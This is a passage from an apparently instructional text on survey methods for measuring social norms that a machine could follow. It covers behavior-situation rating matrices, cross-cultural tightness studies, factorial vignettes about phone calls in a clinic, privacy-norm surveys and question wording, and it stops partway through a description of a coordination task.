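For eating in the library, the predicted rating is 4.3 + 3.1 − 4.3 = 3.1. People rated it 1.5, so the residual, the actual rating minus the predicted one, is −1.6. The other residuals are calculated the same way.

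| Residual | Library | Restaurant | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | −1.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Read | +2.1 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Talk on the phone | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

These residuals are the interaction between behavior and situation, and they show what is specific to a setting. Eating and phone calls have almost the same rating in the library, 1.5 and 1.8, but for different reasons. Phone calls rate low there mostly because people rate them lower in general and rate most behaviors low in the library. The low rating for eating is specific to the library, since eating is welcome in the other two places.

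The researcher can also work out how much of the variation comes from each source. She squares the difference between each row mean and the overall mean, adds the squares and multiplies by three, because each row has three cells. This gives 3.84 for behaviors. The same calculation with the column means gives 7.44 for situations, and the squared residuals add up to 12.30 for the interaction. Of the 23.58 total, behaviors account for 16%, situations for 32% and the interaction for 52%. In their much larger matrix, Price and Bouffard found that all three accounted for substantial shares.

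Some of the interaction in such a table is due to chance. Converted to a six-point scale, the error in the US study would be about 0.18 per cell, so chance could explain residuals of 0.1 but not one of −1.6. The residuals also depend on which other situations the researcher included. If she replaced the restaurant and the park with a museum and a concert hall, the residual for eating in the library would shrink toward zero, even though visitors would object to eating there as much as before.

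A machine deciding whether to act needs the rating, not the residual. If people rated setting fire to things as low as possible everywhere, its residual in the library would be positive, because the formula would predict an even lower rating in such a strict place. Residuals are more useful for deciding what to carry over to a new setting. If a behavior's residuals are small everywhere, its row mean and the new setting's column mean should predict its rating there fairly well. A strongly negative residual, such as the one for eating in the library, suggests a rule that may not hold elsewhere.

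Whole columns can serve the same purpose. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, correlated situations with each other across behaviors and found four clusters of situations. The behaviors also formed four clusters, some of which were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations. If the library's column closely resembled a museum's, a designer could use the library's norm set as a first draft for the museum.

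### Strict and permissive situations

Price and Bouffard called the strictness of a situation "situational constraint" and measured it by the average rating of all behaviors in that situation, with lower averages meaning more constraint. Church, job interviews and elevators were highly constrained, while one's own room, the park and the dormitory lounge were not. In a second study, they asked 42 other people direct questions about the situations, such as how much one has to watch what one does there. People said they had to watch themselves and could easily be embarrassed in the situations with low averages.

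Gelfand and colleagues extended the idea to 33 nations. Between 2000 and 2003, they surveyed 6,823 people, about half of them students, on 12 behaviors in 15 situations, including a library and a doctor's office. They were studying whether nations differ in "tightness", meaning how many strong norms a nation has and how little deviance its people tolerate. People in tighter nations reported more constraint in everyday situations (r = 0.55). Respondents' nation accounted for 31% of the variation in overall constraint.

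Different countries ranked the situations by constraint in nearly the same order. *The culture of the situation* (Gelfand and Lun, 2013) reports an average correlation of 0.95 between their rankings. Job interviews, funerals and libraries were among the strictest settings everywhere, and bedrooms, parks and parties were among the most permissive. The level of constraint did differ between countries, so that a library, for example, is less constraining in Australia than in Japan. For the eight situations also used in the 1974 study, the constraint scores in the two US samples correlated at 0.92. Observers in Estonia and Greece have since found that actual behavior matches such ratings to some degree.

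A setting's constraint score gives a machine a reasonable default for actions nobody has rated, such as being more cautious in a library than in a park. But the score depends on the list of behaviors. Most of the 12 were noisy, emotional or intimate, such as arguing, singing, crying and kissing, which are less acceptable in a library than at a party. A list with more quiet activities would make the library seem less constrained.

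The study's figures for agreement also look more impressive than they are. Within nations, agreement about each situation averaged 0.95 to 0.96 on an index with a maximum of 1. For J items, the index is

J(1 − v) ÷ [J(1 − v) + v],

where v is the variance in people's answers to a typical item, divided by the variance that random answers would produce. With 12 behaviors as the items, an index of 0.95 requires a v of only 0.39. Random answers on a six-point scale have a variance of 2.92, so the variance within a typical cell is about 1.1 and the standard deviation about one point. That leaves room for one person to call a behavior "somewhat appropriate" and another to call it "very inappropriate". The index is high because it describes 12 items together, and a designer who needs to know about phone calls in the library has only one.

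### Thirty-seven behaviors in the United States

In the 2023 US study, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova used Price and Bouffard's situations and scale with a longer list of behaviors. They recruited 555 people online, with a rough balance of men and women, younger and older people, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without college degrees. Average ratings across all 15 situations ranged from 0.71 for fighting to 7.70 for drinking water, with talking on the phone at 4.08.

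They then divided the participants by gender, age, education and political views in turn, and correlated the behavior averages of the two halves, which gave correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. Liberals and conservatives, for example, put the 37 behaviors in nearly the same order. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer, but averaging over 15 situations smooths out most disagreements about particular places. Older and younger people could disagree about phones in a library and the correlation could still be 0.98. When the researchers instead divided the situations into two random groups, the correlations fell to between 0.83 and 0.92, so the choice of situations affected the averages more than the choice of people did.

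They also asked how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behavior is. An index of these four qualities explained 62% of the differences between the behaviors' average ratings. Such qualities give a rough first estimate of the average rating of a behavior that nobody has rated yet, but not of its rating in a particular setting.

### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people for their 2025 study. They took 12 behaviors and ten situations from the 33-nation survey, including the library but not the doctor's office, and added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone to the behaviors. Each person rated a random subset of the 150 combinations of behavior and situation on the six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to 2.5. Within each society, a combination had 54 ratings on average, but some had only one.

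Societies agreed to a surprising extent. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that ratings varied much more between behaviors within a society than between societies for the same behavior. Part of this agreement may come from how the items were chosen. For the earlier survey, focus groups in each nation had checked a longer list of 34 behaviors and 35 situations, and Gelfand and colleagues kept only items that were relevant and unambiguous everywhere. Norms about acts that matter in only a few cultures were therefore unlikely to be included.

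The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of a behavior would see as its main problem. Respondents could answer that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, that there was some other problem, or that nobody would disapprove. Most people considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies senseless.

These concerns depend on the situation to very different degrees. The researchers found that the behavior alone left 9% of the variation unexplained for vulgarity, 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. People who find cursing vulgar in one setting will probably find it vulgar in another, so a researcher with few respondents can collect fewer vulgarity ratings. But whether laughing is inconsiderate depends on whether others are trying to read, so the researcher has to ask about inconsiderateness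 in each setting.

Across the 150 cells, the more people named inconsiderateness or lack of sense, the lower the situation-specific rating (r = −0.95). The researchers computed these ratings by subtracting only the behavior's average, so unlike the residuals in the example above, they still include the strictness of the situation. The correlation also explains less than it seems to, because respondents who thought that nobody would disapprove named no concern, so the measure of concern partly repeats the measure of appropriateness.

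Societies differed in how much weight they gave to each concern. Eriksson and colleagues used dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin, to measure whether people put protecting individuals before loyalty, authority and purity. Societies that prioritized protecting individuals were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behavior and less so about inconsiderate behavior.

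The main analysis compared the new ratings from 22 societies with those from 2000 to 2003. The overall change was only about 0.03 points on a scale five points wide, although the paper's title states that norms have become more permissive. Ratings of particular behaviors changed more than the overall average.

| Behavior | Average change | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cry | +0.56 | 100% |
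| Listen to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eat | +0.28 | 86% |
| Talk | −0.02 | 45% |
| Laugh | −0.19 | 41% |
| Argue | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirt | −0.34 | 18% |

People became slightly less tolerant of vulgar behavior, although the researchers had expected them to become more tolerant. Arguing has also become less acceptable in the United States since 1974, but the earlier ratings came from students and the recent ones from a broader sample. A designer could use a twenty-year-old matrix for most of these behaviors with little error, but it would understate the acceptability of headphones by half a point.

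### Appropriate, permitted and required

Visitors would probably rate both reading and returning a borrowed book "extremely appropriate", although only the second is a duty. The scale has no higher rating for duties. The US study avoided this problem by leaving out clearly obligatory behaviors, which suits a comparison of how acceptable behaviors are. But a norm set built from such data would contain prohibitions and permissions but no prescriptions.

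Low ratings are ambiguous too. In the US study, doing a jigsaw puzzle averaged 3.00, slightly below cursing at 3.08. Hardly anyone has a rule against jigsaw puzzles, but doing one in an elevator or at a job interview is strange, and respondents apparently rated it low for that reason. A machine that treated every low rating as a prohibition would wrongly learn that strange behavior is forbidden.

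One remedy follows from deontic logic, in which an action is obligatory if not doing it is impermissible. The researcher asks respondents to rate doing the action and, separately, not doing it. The numbers below are invented.

| In the library | Doing it | Not doing it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a borrowed book | 5.9 | 1.4 | Prescription |
| Read | 5.9 | 5.2 | Permission |
| Talk on the phone at a reading table | 1.8 | 5.9 | Prohibition |
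| Do a jigsaw puzzle at a reading table | 2.6 | 5.8 | Prohibition, or merely odd |

The second rating separates the book from the reading but can't show whether the puzzle is just odd or breaks a rule. She can borrow the question about concerns from the 2025 survey to help find out. If most people say the puzzle lacks sense, it is probably just odd. If they say it is inconsiderate because it takes up the whole table, visitors may hold each other to a rule against it.

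People may have trouble with "How appropriate is it not to talk on the phone here?", as they seem to have had with "not allowed". A simpler alternative is a second scale, headed "Must one do this here?", with the answers "must not", "should not", "may", "should" and "must". Each answer gives both the deontic operator and a rough deontic force, and the scale fits Malle's scale from −1 to +1. Unlike the paired ratings, however, it cannot show that people would object whatever one did. For example, a visitor whose neighbor is snoring may face disapproval both for waking him and for letting him snore.

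None of the studies described here asked either question. It makes sense to keep the appropriateness scale for all situations, so that her results can be compared with theirs, and to add the "must" scale only for the setting where the machine will work. For 25 behaviors, this adds 25 questions, which she can also divide among respondents.

### What else the matrix leaves out

To fill every cell, researchers need behaviors that people could perform almost anywhere. Gelfand and colleagues excluded running because nobody can run on a bus, and the US study's definition of an everyday behavior includes the same requirement. This requirement excludes returning books, reshelving them and waiting at the checkout desk, although a library could hardly work without norms about them. Researchers can put these behaviors in a separate block that respondents rate only for the library. They can't calculate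 residuals for this block, but they don't need a statistic to show that a rule about checking out books is specific to libraries.

An average can also hide disagreement. If half the visitors rate typing on a laptop 3 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 3.5. If half rate it 1 and the other half rate it 6, the average is still 3.5. In the first case, visitors agree that typing is borderline, while in the second, half of them strongly object to it. The standard deviations, 0.5 and 2.5, distinguish the two cases, so the researcher should report them along with the averages and look at the distribution wherever the spread is large. More respondents would make the average more precise without revealing the split. If the split is between groups such as students and retirees, or patients and nurses, the researcher should make a separate matrix for each group.

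Most of the cross-cultural ratings come from students. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which uses the 90-society survey as a benchmark for language models, reports an average student share of 70% and an average age of 28. It also reports that averages based on students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for the full samples. But students make up most of the full samples, so the two could hardly have differed much. Comparing students with everyone else would be a better test. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention check, though the main results were similar without those who failed. A designer can avoid a mostly student sample by recruiting people who use the library, whatever their age.

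Some questions can't be asked, however they are worded. Because of local ethics rules, the survey omitted questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait. These cells are probably not missing at random, because a subject too sensitive for a questionnaire is likely to have strict norms. Filling them with the average rating from other societies would make the norms look looser than they are. The same could happen in a clinic whose management forbids questions about undressing. The researcher should mark such cells as unasked and look for the norm in another way.

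The short labels also don't specify who is acting. One item in the 33-nation survey was crying at the doctor's office. Most respondents presumably imagined a patient and would have answered differently for the doctor. The 2025 survey included five contexts that described the person acting or the people nearby, but the published analysis leaves them out. Adding a sentence that assigns a role, like the one in the free-listing study, would make clear who is acting in each question. But treating patients, nurses and visitors as separate roles would triple the number of cells in a clinic's matrix.

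The reasons for a behavior are harder to add to the matrix. A respondent who rates "talk on the phone in a library" has to guess who is calling and how much the call disturbs others. If one respondent imagines a chat between friends and another imagines an emergency, their ratings will differ even though they hold the same norm. Adding a column for each combination of details would soon make the matrix too large, so the researcher would do better to vary these details systematically within a single setting.

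## Varying the situation with factorial vignettes

Factorial vignettes supply the details that respondents would otherwise have to guess when rating a behavior. The researcher can change those details from one vignette to the next to find out which ones make a phone call acceptable.

The method comes from the sociologist Peter Rossi. According to NYU Shanghai's summary of a talk by the sociologist Guillermina Jasso, it grew out of comments on Rossi's dissertation by his adviser, Paul Lazarsfeld. Lazarsfeld discussed showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi combined this idea with the factorial experiment, which varies several features at once, and used the result in ordinary surveys. *Factorial Survey Experiments* (Auspurg and Hinz 2015) is a practical guide.

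Sociologists have used the method to study norms much like those of a clinic. Karl-Dieter Opp, for example, used vignettes to study when a norm against smoking emerges. In one, reprinted in a review by Treischl and Wolbring in *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022), a Mr. Müller smokes in a first-class restaurant that prohibits it. Nobody else is smoking, and he stays only long enough for a beer. Other versions change these details.

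### May someone take a phone call in a clinic?

The researcher chooses four dimensions for this question.

| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Role of the person who is called | patient, visitor, nurse |
| Place | waiting room, consulting room |
| Urgent call | no, yes |
| Others present | no, yes |

The full set of combinations, called the vignette universe, has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 members. Two of them might read as follows.

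> A patient is in the consulting room of a clinic. Other people are in the room. The patient's phone rings. A school is calling about an accident. The patient answers and talks for two minutes.

> A nurse is in the waiting room of a clinic. Nobody else is in the room. The nurse's own phone rings. It is a friend who wants to chat. The nurse answers and talks for two minutes.

Below each vignette, respondents rate how acceptable people at the clinic would find the behavior described, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Everything except the dimensions stays the same across vignettes, including the length of the call. Even so, the meaning of a level in one dimension can change with the level of another. The "other people" in a waiting room are probably strangers, but in a consulting room they include a doctor whom the patient is keeping waiting.

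All 24 cases are possible. A visitor is seldom alone in a consulting room, but rare cases like this are worth keeping if the machine might encounter them. If the researcher adds a fifth dimension, whether an examination is in progress, the universe doubles to 48. But an examination needs a consulting room and at least two people, so 18 of the 24 new vignettes make no sense. She should remove them, because respondents who read about an examination in an empty waiting room may stop taking the task seriously. The remaining examinations all occur in consulting rooms with at least two people, so she can estimate their effect only there.

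Rating 24 similar stories is tedious, so she divides them into three decks of eight and gives each respondent one deck at random. Each deck contains all eight combinations of place, urgency and others present. She rotates the roles across decks so that every combination appears once with each role. With 120 respondents, each vignette gets about 40 ratings.

### From ratings to a conditional norm

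The model for respondent i is

rating = b₀ + b₁ · visitor + b₂ · nurse + b₃ · consulting + b₄ · urgent + b₅ · others + b₆ · (consulting × urgent) + uᵢ + error.

With features coded 1 or 0 as before, the intercept b₀ is the average rating when a patient takes an ordinary call alone in the waiting room. The product term is an interaction, which lets the effect of urgency differ between the two places. The respondent effect uᵢ is positive for people who rate everything leniently and negative for strict ones. Without it, the analysis would treat eight ratings from one person as ratings from eight people. Verneuer-Emre and colleagues recommend multilevel models, which include such effects.

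Suppose the estimates are as follows.

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Intercept | 5.5 |
| Visitor | −0.2 |
| Nurse | −0.7 |
| Consulting room | −2.8 |
| Urgent | +0.4 |
| Others present | −1.0 |
| Consulting room × urgent | +2.4 |

When others are in the room, the terms add up to a predicted urgency effect of only 0.4 points in the waiting room but 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8 points in the consulting room.

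| | Waiting room, not urgent | Waiting room, urgent | Consulting room, not urgent | Consulting room, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Visitor | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Nurse | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Suppose the researcher counts averages below the scale's midpoint of 4 as prohibitions and averages above it as permissions. The first two rows then give the conditional norm that patients and visitors must not take calls in the consulting room unless the call is urgent. The same norm holds when nobody else is present. Every prediction is then one point higher, but an ordinary call in the consulting room still gets only 2.7 or 2.5.

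Leaving out the interaction would give wrong answers. The best-fitting model without it has an intercept of 4.9 and effects of −1.6 for the consulting room and +1.6 for urgency. For a patient with others present, it predicts 3.9 for both an ordinary call in the waiting room and an urgent one in the consulting room. A machine that relied on these predictions would object to two calls that people accept.

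The nurse's row shows that a verdict can also change without an interaction. Being a nurse lowers the rating by the same 0.7 points in every situation, but when others are present this brings two of the ratings below 4. These ratings don't establish that nurses must not take even urgent calls in an occupied consulting room. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean of 40 ratings has a standard error of about 0.24, so 3.8 and 4.2 are both too close to the midpoint to classify. The model also assumes that being a nurse lowers ratings equally in both rooms, so the researcher should test an interaction between role and place before giving nurses a rule of their own. She should choose such interactions before seeing the data, because if she tries every possible one, some will look important by chance.

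Like an average rating, an average equation can hide disagreement. If urgency excuses a call completely for half the respondents and not at all for the rest, b₄ and b₆ describe neither group. *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments* (Jasso, 2006) explains how to estimate a separate equation for each person and study how the equations differ. The clinic model has seven coefficients, so eight ratings are far too few to estimate one person's equation, but a small group of nurses could rate all 24 vignettes, perhaps in two sittings.

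### When the full set is too large

Six dimensions with four levels each produce a universe of 4,096 possible vignettes. Dülmer (2015) distinguishes two ways of drawing from this universe. In a random design, respondents get different random samples, which together represent the universe. In a quota design, the researcher constructs one or a few sets that preserve the universe's central features. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, warn that the choice of design strongly affects how researchers can analyze and interpret the answers.

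The clinic example shows why. Suppose the researcher wants only half of the 24 vignettes and keeps those in which others are present either at an urgent call in the consulting room or at an ordinary call in the waiting room, and absent in the remaining cases. Every level still appears equally often, and no two dimensions are correlated. For a patient, the four remaining vignettes have these predicted ratings:

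- consulting room, urgent, others present: 4.5
- waiting room, not urgent, others present: 4.5
- consulting room, not urgent, alone: 2.7
- waiting room, urgent, alone: 5.9

The average rating is 4.5 with others present and 4.3 without. The researcher would conclude that having others present makes calls slightly more acceptable, when it lowers the rating by a full point. This error is due to what statisticians call aliasing: in this half of the vignette universe, the effect of other people can't be separated from the interaction between place and urgency.

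Using only half of the combinations does less damage when there are more dimensions. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cut a design with four two-level factors from 16 combinations to eight, which reduced the number of participants it needed. A well-chosen half keeps the effect of each factor separate from pairwise interactions, but it still aliases some of those interactions with each other. This is acceptable for finding out which factors matter, but less so for studying norms, because their exceptions are often interactions. In *Vignette Analysis*, Julia Kleinewiese suggests that social scientists use "resolution V" designs as standard where possible. These keep single effects and pairwise interactions separate, but usually need more vignettes.

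When dimensions have different numbers of levels, such as two, three and five, there may be no classical fraction of a convenient size. Researchers then often use a computer to search for a D-efficient design, which makes the dimensions as nearly uncorrelated and their levels as nearly equal in frequency as the set size allows. The search protects only the interactions that the researcher specifies.

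### Privacy norms as combinations

Some of the largest surveys of this kind concern privacy. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information is shared. A patient may accept a doctor seeing their medical record in confidence but object to an employer seeing it.

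Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, reexamined older surveys that had asked people how sensitive different kinds of information were without saying who would use it or why. They gave 569 respondents vignettes that varied the recipient and conditions, and concluded that how information is used affects people's expectations more than its type or sensitivity does. Asking whether phone calls are acceptable "in a clinic" has the same defect, because the question doesn't say who is calling or why.

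Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, used the approach on a much larger scale. They crossed eight devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and 13 conditions, including no condition. Of the 7,488 possible combinations, they kept 3,840 after removing those that made little sense, such as a refrigerator reporting its owner's heart rate. They divided these into 48 sets, each with one device and one type of information, and assigned each participant one set. The analysis covered 1,731 US adults, who rated flows from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The whole survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

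Most flows were unacceptable on average. The owner's consent was the only condition that produced positive averages for every recipient, from 0.58 to 1.38. Flows used for advertising averaged between −1.51 and −1.24, lower than flows with no stated condition. In an emergency, people accepted flows to every recipient except intelligence agencies. Some factors also seemed to interact, since flows about eating habits averaged −0.35 when they came from a refrigerator but between −0.73 and −0.53 from other devices.

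Averages for pairs of recipient and condition ranged from −1.53 to 1.38, while those for pairs of device and information ranged from −0.87 to −0.23. The wider range for recipients and conditions may mean that people care mainly about who receives information and on what terms, but it may also reflect the survey's design. Each participant saw the same device and type of information throughout, while the recipients and conditions changed from row to row, which may have drawn attention to them. A survey that fixed the recipient and varied the device might find a smaller difference between the two ranges.

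For a clinic, the same design could combine different senders, recipients and pieces of information about a patient, for example to ask whether a robot may tell a visitor that an appointment has ended. It suits a designer who needs an initial overview of many rules. Apthorpe and colleagues mainly averaged responses over pairs of features, and they suggest statistical models for more complicated relationships. With about 37 people per information flow, the estimate for a single flow is no more precise than in the clinic survey.

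### Scenarios without a full factorial design

A robot must often choose between several actions that each follow a different norm. For *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) wrote 15 scenarios about a household robot, each with two or three possible actions, for a total of 39 actions. They asked 301 people in the United States and 435 in China to rate the actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Every participant read a randomly chosen version of each scenario.

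In one scenario, a robot overhears at a dinner party that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient. The researchers varied whether the allergy was slight or severe, whether the guests were friends or family, and whether the owner or the robot was serving, which made eight versions. Other scenarios had different features and between one and eight versions. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of severity at the dinner table, but could not compare it with the effect of severity in the hallway or the bathroom. A full factorial design across all scenarios would have allowed that comparison.

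In both countries, participants most preferred that the robot tell only the owner. On average, US participants rated interrupting the conversation above doing nothing (4.49 against 1.66), while Chinese participants rated doing nothing above interrupting (4.21 against 3.56). When an emergency arose while the owner was in the bathroom, US participants preferred that the robot go straight in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking), while Chinese participants slightly preferred knocking (4.79 against 4.56). Participants were more willing to have the robot enter at once for a fire than for a burst pipe.

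These numbers don't necessarily reflect different norms. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common and less of a concern in Asia, so Chinese participants may have thought the guest was in less danger. The samples also differed in average age (41 and 31) and in the share of women. Some options combined an action with a reason, such as doing nothing because of table manners, so participants who gave a low rating may have been rejecting either the action or the reason. A designer who borrows the format should describe only the action and ask about the danger separately. The format shows which of several imperfect actions people prefer, whereas the clinic vignettes only show whether taking the call is acceptable.

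### What can distort the estimates

The survey measures the effects of only those details that the researcher thought to vary, and respondents fill in the rest. If the vignettes don't mention loudness, people may imagine a nurse speaking quietly and a visitor speaking loudly, and their dislike of noise will look like an effect of role. Researchers can use stories of violations to find details to vary before they write the vignettes, and can ask respondents after the last one, "What else would you have wanted to know?"

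Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, points out that a dimension's average effect depends on how often the levels of the other dimensions occur. This is true even when the effect is estimated correctly. In the clinic survey, half the calls are urgent, so moving from the waiting room to the consulting room lowers the average rating by 1.6. If one call in ten were urgent, which may be more realistic, the move would lower it by 2.8 − 0.1 × 2.4 = 2.56. A designer should therefore use the predictions for specific cases rather than a ranking of dimensions by average effect.

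Respondents may also pay attention to a detail because it keeps changing. Auspurg and Hinz write that dimensions with more levels attract more attention and have a larger effect on judgments. In the clinic survey, this could give extra weight to role, which has three levels. Pickett adds that the range of levels matters, so place and company might seem trivial if the urgent call were about a dying parent. A simple check is to analyze only the first vignette each respondent rated, before they could notice what was varying. With 120 respondents, about 60 first vignettes would contain an urgent call and 60 an ordinary one, enough to detect an effect of 1.6 points but not to test every interaction.

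Long vignettes and large decks tire people. The number of vignettes per person varies widely. In Martin's survey of privacy on mobile devices, 1,915 respondents rated 77,480 vignettes, about 40 each. Treischl and Wolbring still list the effects of complexity among the method's unresolved questions. The evidence is mixed on whether tables work better than paragraphs, though tables may be easier to scan. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, gave 408 students 20 vignettes each and found no difference between running text and tables. Cassel, Magnusson and Lundmark, in *Vignette Analysis*, preferred tables for a related design called a conjoint experiment. Students are used to reading and patients may not be, so a clinic should try both formats with its own patients.

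The order of vignettes can also affect ratings. A respondent who gives the first bad case a 1 has no lower rating left for a worse one. Showing the most extreme cases first might prevent this, but Sauer and colleagues got similar results with random order and recommend it. Random order also keeps fatigue from affecting the same vignettes every time.

### Judgments and conduct

People may not act as they say they would. The most favorable test used Swiss towns that had held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship until 2003. Voters had received leaflets describing each applicant, so researchers knew what information the voters had. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recruited 1,979 citizens from the same towns, showed them fictitious applicants with the same seven attributes,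 and compared the attributes' effects in the survey with their effects in the referendums. Each person judged applicants in one of five formats.

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The best format was a table that showed two applicants side by side and asked for a separate decision on each. It reproduced this penalty almost exactly, and across 21 effects it was off by 2 percentage points on average. A paragraph about a single applicant looked most like the leaflets but did much worse, and none of its estimated effects of origin was distinguishable from zero. In that format, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% with the paired table, and Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that many were not paying attention.

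A researcher could show two phone calls side by side and ask for a rating of each. She should recruit people from the clinic rather than whoever is convenient. When the team repeated one of the paired designs with students and staff at a university in Zurich, the largest error was 28 percentage points.

Even the best format underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting 21% when voters had rejected 37% of the actual applicants. If the same holds for norms, a factorial survey can reliably show that urgency makes a call more acceptable, but not the exact point at which calls become acceptable. That would make the cut-off at 4 the weakest part of the clinic analysis. The researcher can check it by asking a separate group whether people at the clinic would object to the calls in a few of the vignettes, then moving the cut-off to the rating at which about half say yes.

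A later test was less favorable. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications for apprenticeships to German employers. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the field and had no effect in the survey. Dropping out of college made no clear difference in the field but put applicants at a 5-point disadvantage in the survey. Restricting the analysis to respondents who were less inclined to give answers that made them look good, or who took more time, did not bring the survey results closer to the field results.

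Pickett objects that the two experiments differed in the applicants' names, photographs and range of grades, and calculates that only 310 of the 3,840 survey ratings concerned applicants who matched those in the field on grades, social background and education. Forster and Neugebauer (2025), in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, reply that a perfect match is impossible, since real applications compete with others that researchers can't control. Their results also stayed the same when they controlled for names and photographs in the survey. Pickett's objection weakens the claim that the method cannot be used to study hiring, but does not show that the survey predicted what these employers did.

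The dispute matters less for studying norms than for predicting behavior, and Forster and Neugebauer themselves recommend the method for normative judgments. An employer who rates applicants equally in a survey and then favors German names may be reporting the norm correctly while breaking it. Nurses may agree that nobody should chat on the phone in front of a patient, and do it anyway.

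## Wording questions to get the community's norm rather than a private or flattering answer

A nurse who chats on the phone in front of patients can still report the norm against it if the researcher asks about the norm rather than the nurse's own habits or opinions. These three questions are easy to mix up in a questionnaire.

### Four questions about one phone call

Suppose a woman at a reading table answers her phone in a whisper. The researcher could ask a regular visitor four questions about it.

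| Question | His answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you think this is all right? | Yes, if she keeps it short. | His private opinion |
| Do most regular visitors think it is all right? | No, they'd want her to go outside. | What he believes others demand |
| How many visitors do it? | About half of those who get a call. | His estimate of prevalence |
| Would anyone tell her off? | No, the librarians step in only if someone is loud. | Enforcement |

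Under the working definition of a norm, a survey needs to ask what the community demands and how many people comply. It doesn't need to ask about respondents' private convictions, which are not norms, or about sanctions, because a norm can exist without them.

A weakness of the second question is that it measures what people think others demand, and they may be wrong. In *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, Görges and Nosenzo (2020) call these beliefs about what others believe second-order beliefs. They argue that norms consist of such beliefs, since people who want approval act on what they think others approve of. When most people misjudge each other's views, this is called pluralistic ignorance. Görges and Nosenzo cite a study of Britain in 2020, which found that before the lockdown most people approved of social distancing but thought that most others did not. The lockdown law quickly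 corrected that belief.

If most library visitors privately accept whispered calls but think the others object, callers will keep going outside. A machine should probably follow that norm for now, but the norm could disappear as soon as visitors learn what the others think. It is therefore worth also asking visitors whether they themselves accept whispered calls, preferably in a separate group.

The choice of words also affects which norm researchers find, according to *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have asked what is "fair", what people "should do" and what is "appropriate". For the library, "Would most regular visitors mind?" is close to the definition and hard to mistake for a question about the posted rules. She should also ask it about the alternatives, such as speaking normally or letting the phone ring.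 If visitors would mind the ringing as much as the call, the norm gives a visitor little reason to ignore the phone.

### Naming the reference group

In a library survey, "most people here" could mean the staff, the regular users or the whole town. Librarians may object to things that visitors never notice, and some townspeople haven't visited since they were children. Respondents with different groups in mind can give different answers even if they all know the norms of each group.

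In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can switch between the norms of different groups. They had 155 students at a US business school, 46 of them born abroad, rate seven possible tips on a $10 lunch and seven arrival times for a meeting in a library. The students first tried, in random order, to match the ratings of another student at the university and of a participant born in the same country. Then they gave their personal views.

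The clearest difference was among 42 students from countries where tips are usually smaller than in the United States. The tip they rated most appropriate was about 3 percentage points lower when matching compatriots than when matching other students at the university. As a group, all the students born abroad also personally favored a slightly lower tip (15.6%) than the one they rated most appropriate when matching students at the university (16.6%). Most of the punctuality differences were too uncertain to count as evidence, partly because only 20 students came from countries with more relaxed norms.

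People don't necessarily make this switch unprompted. Charness and colleagues describe two studies in which people with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, drew on their own group's views only if the researchers had made that identity salient. The researcher should therefore name the group in every question, for example "most people who regularly use this reading room". If the machine will also work behind the desk, she needs a second version of each question that names the staff.

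### Paying for a good guess

Guessing what others think takes more effort than stating an opinion, so some respondents may report their own view instead. Others may misreport what people think to justify their own behavior. As Görges and Nosenzo point out, someone who never wore a mask on the bus during the pandemic might claim that other people didn't mind. Economists try to prevent both problems by paying respondents for accurate guesses.

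In the coordination task that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013, the researcher

1. describes the phone call and names the reference group;
2. has respondents rate the call from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", trying to match the others' ratings;
3. finds the most common rating;
4. pays a bonus to everyone who chose it.

The scale has four points and no neutral middle, which respondents could otherwise all choose just to match each other.

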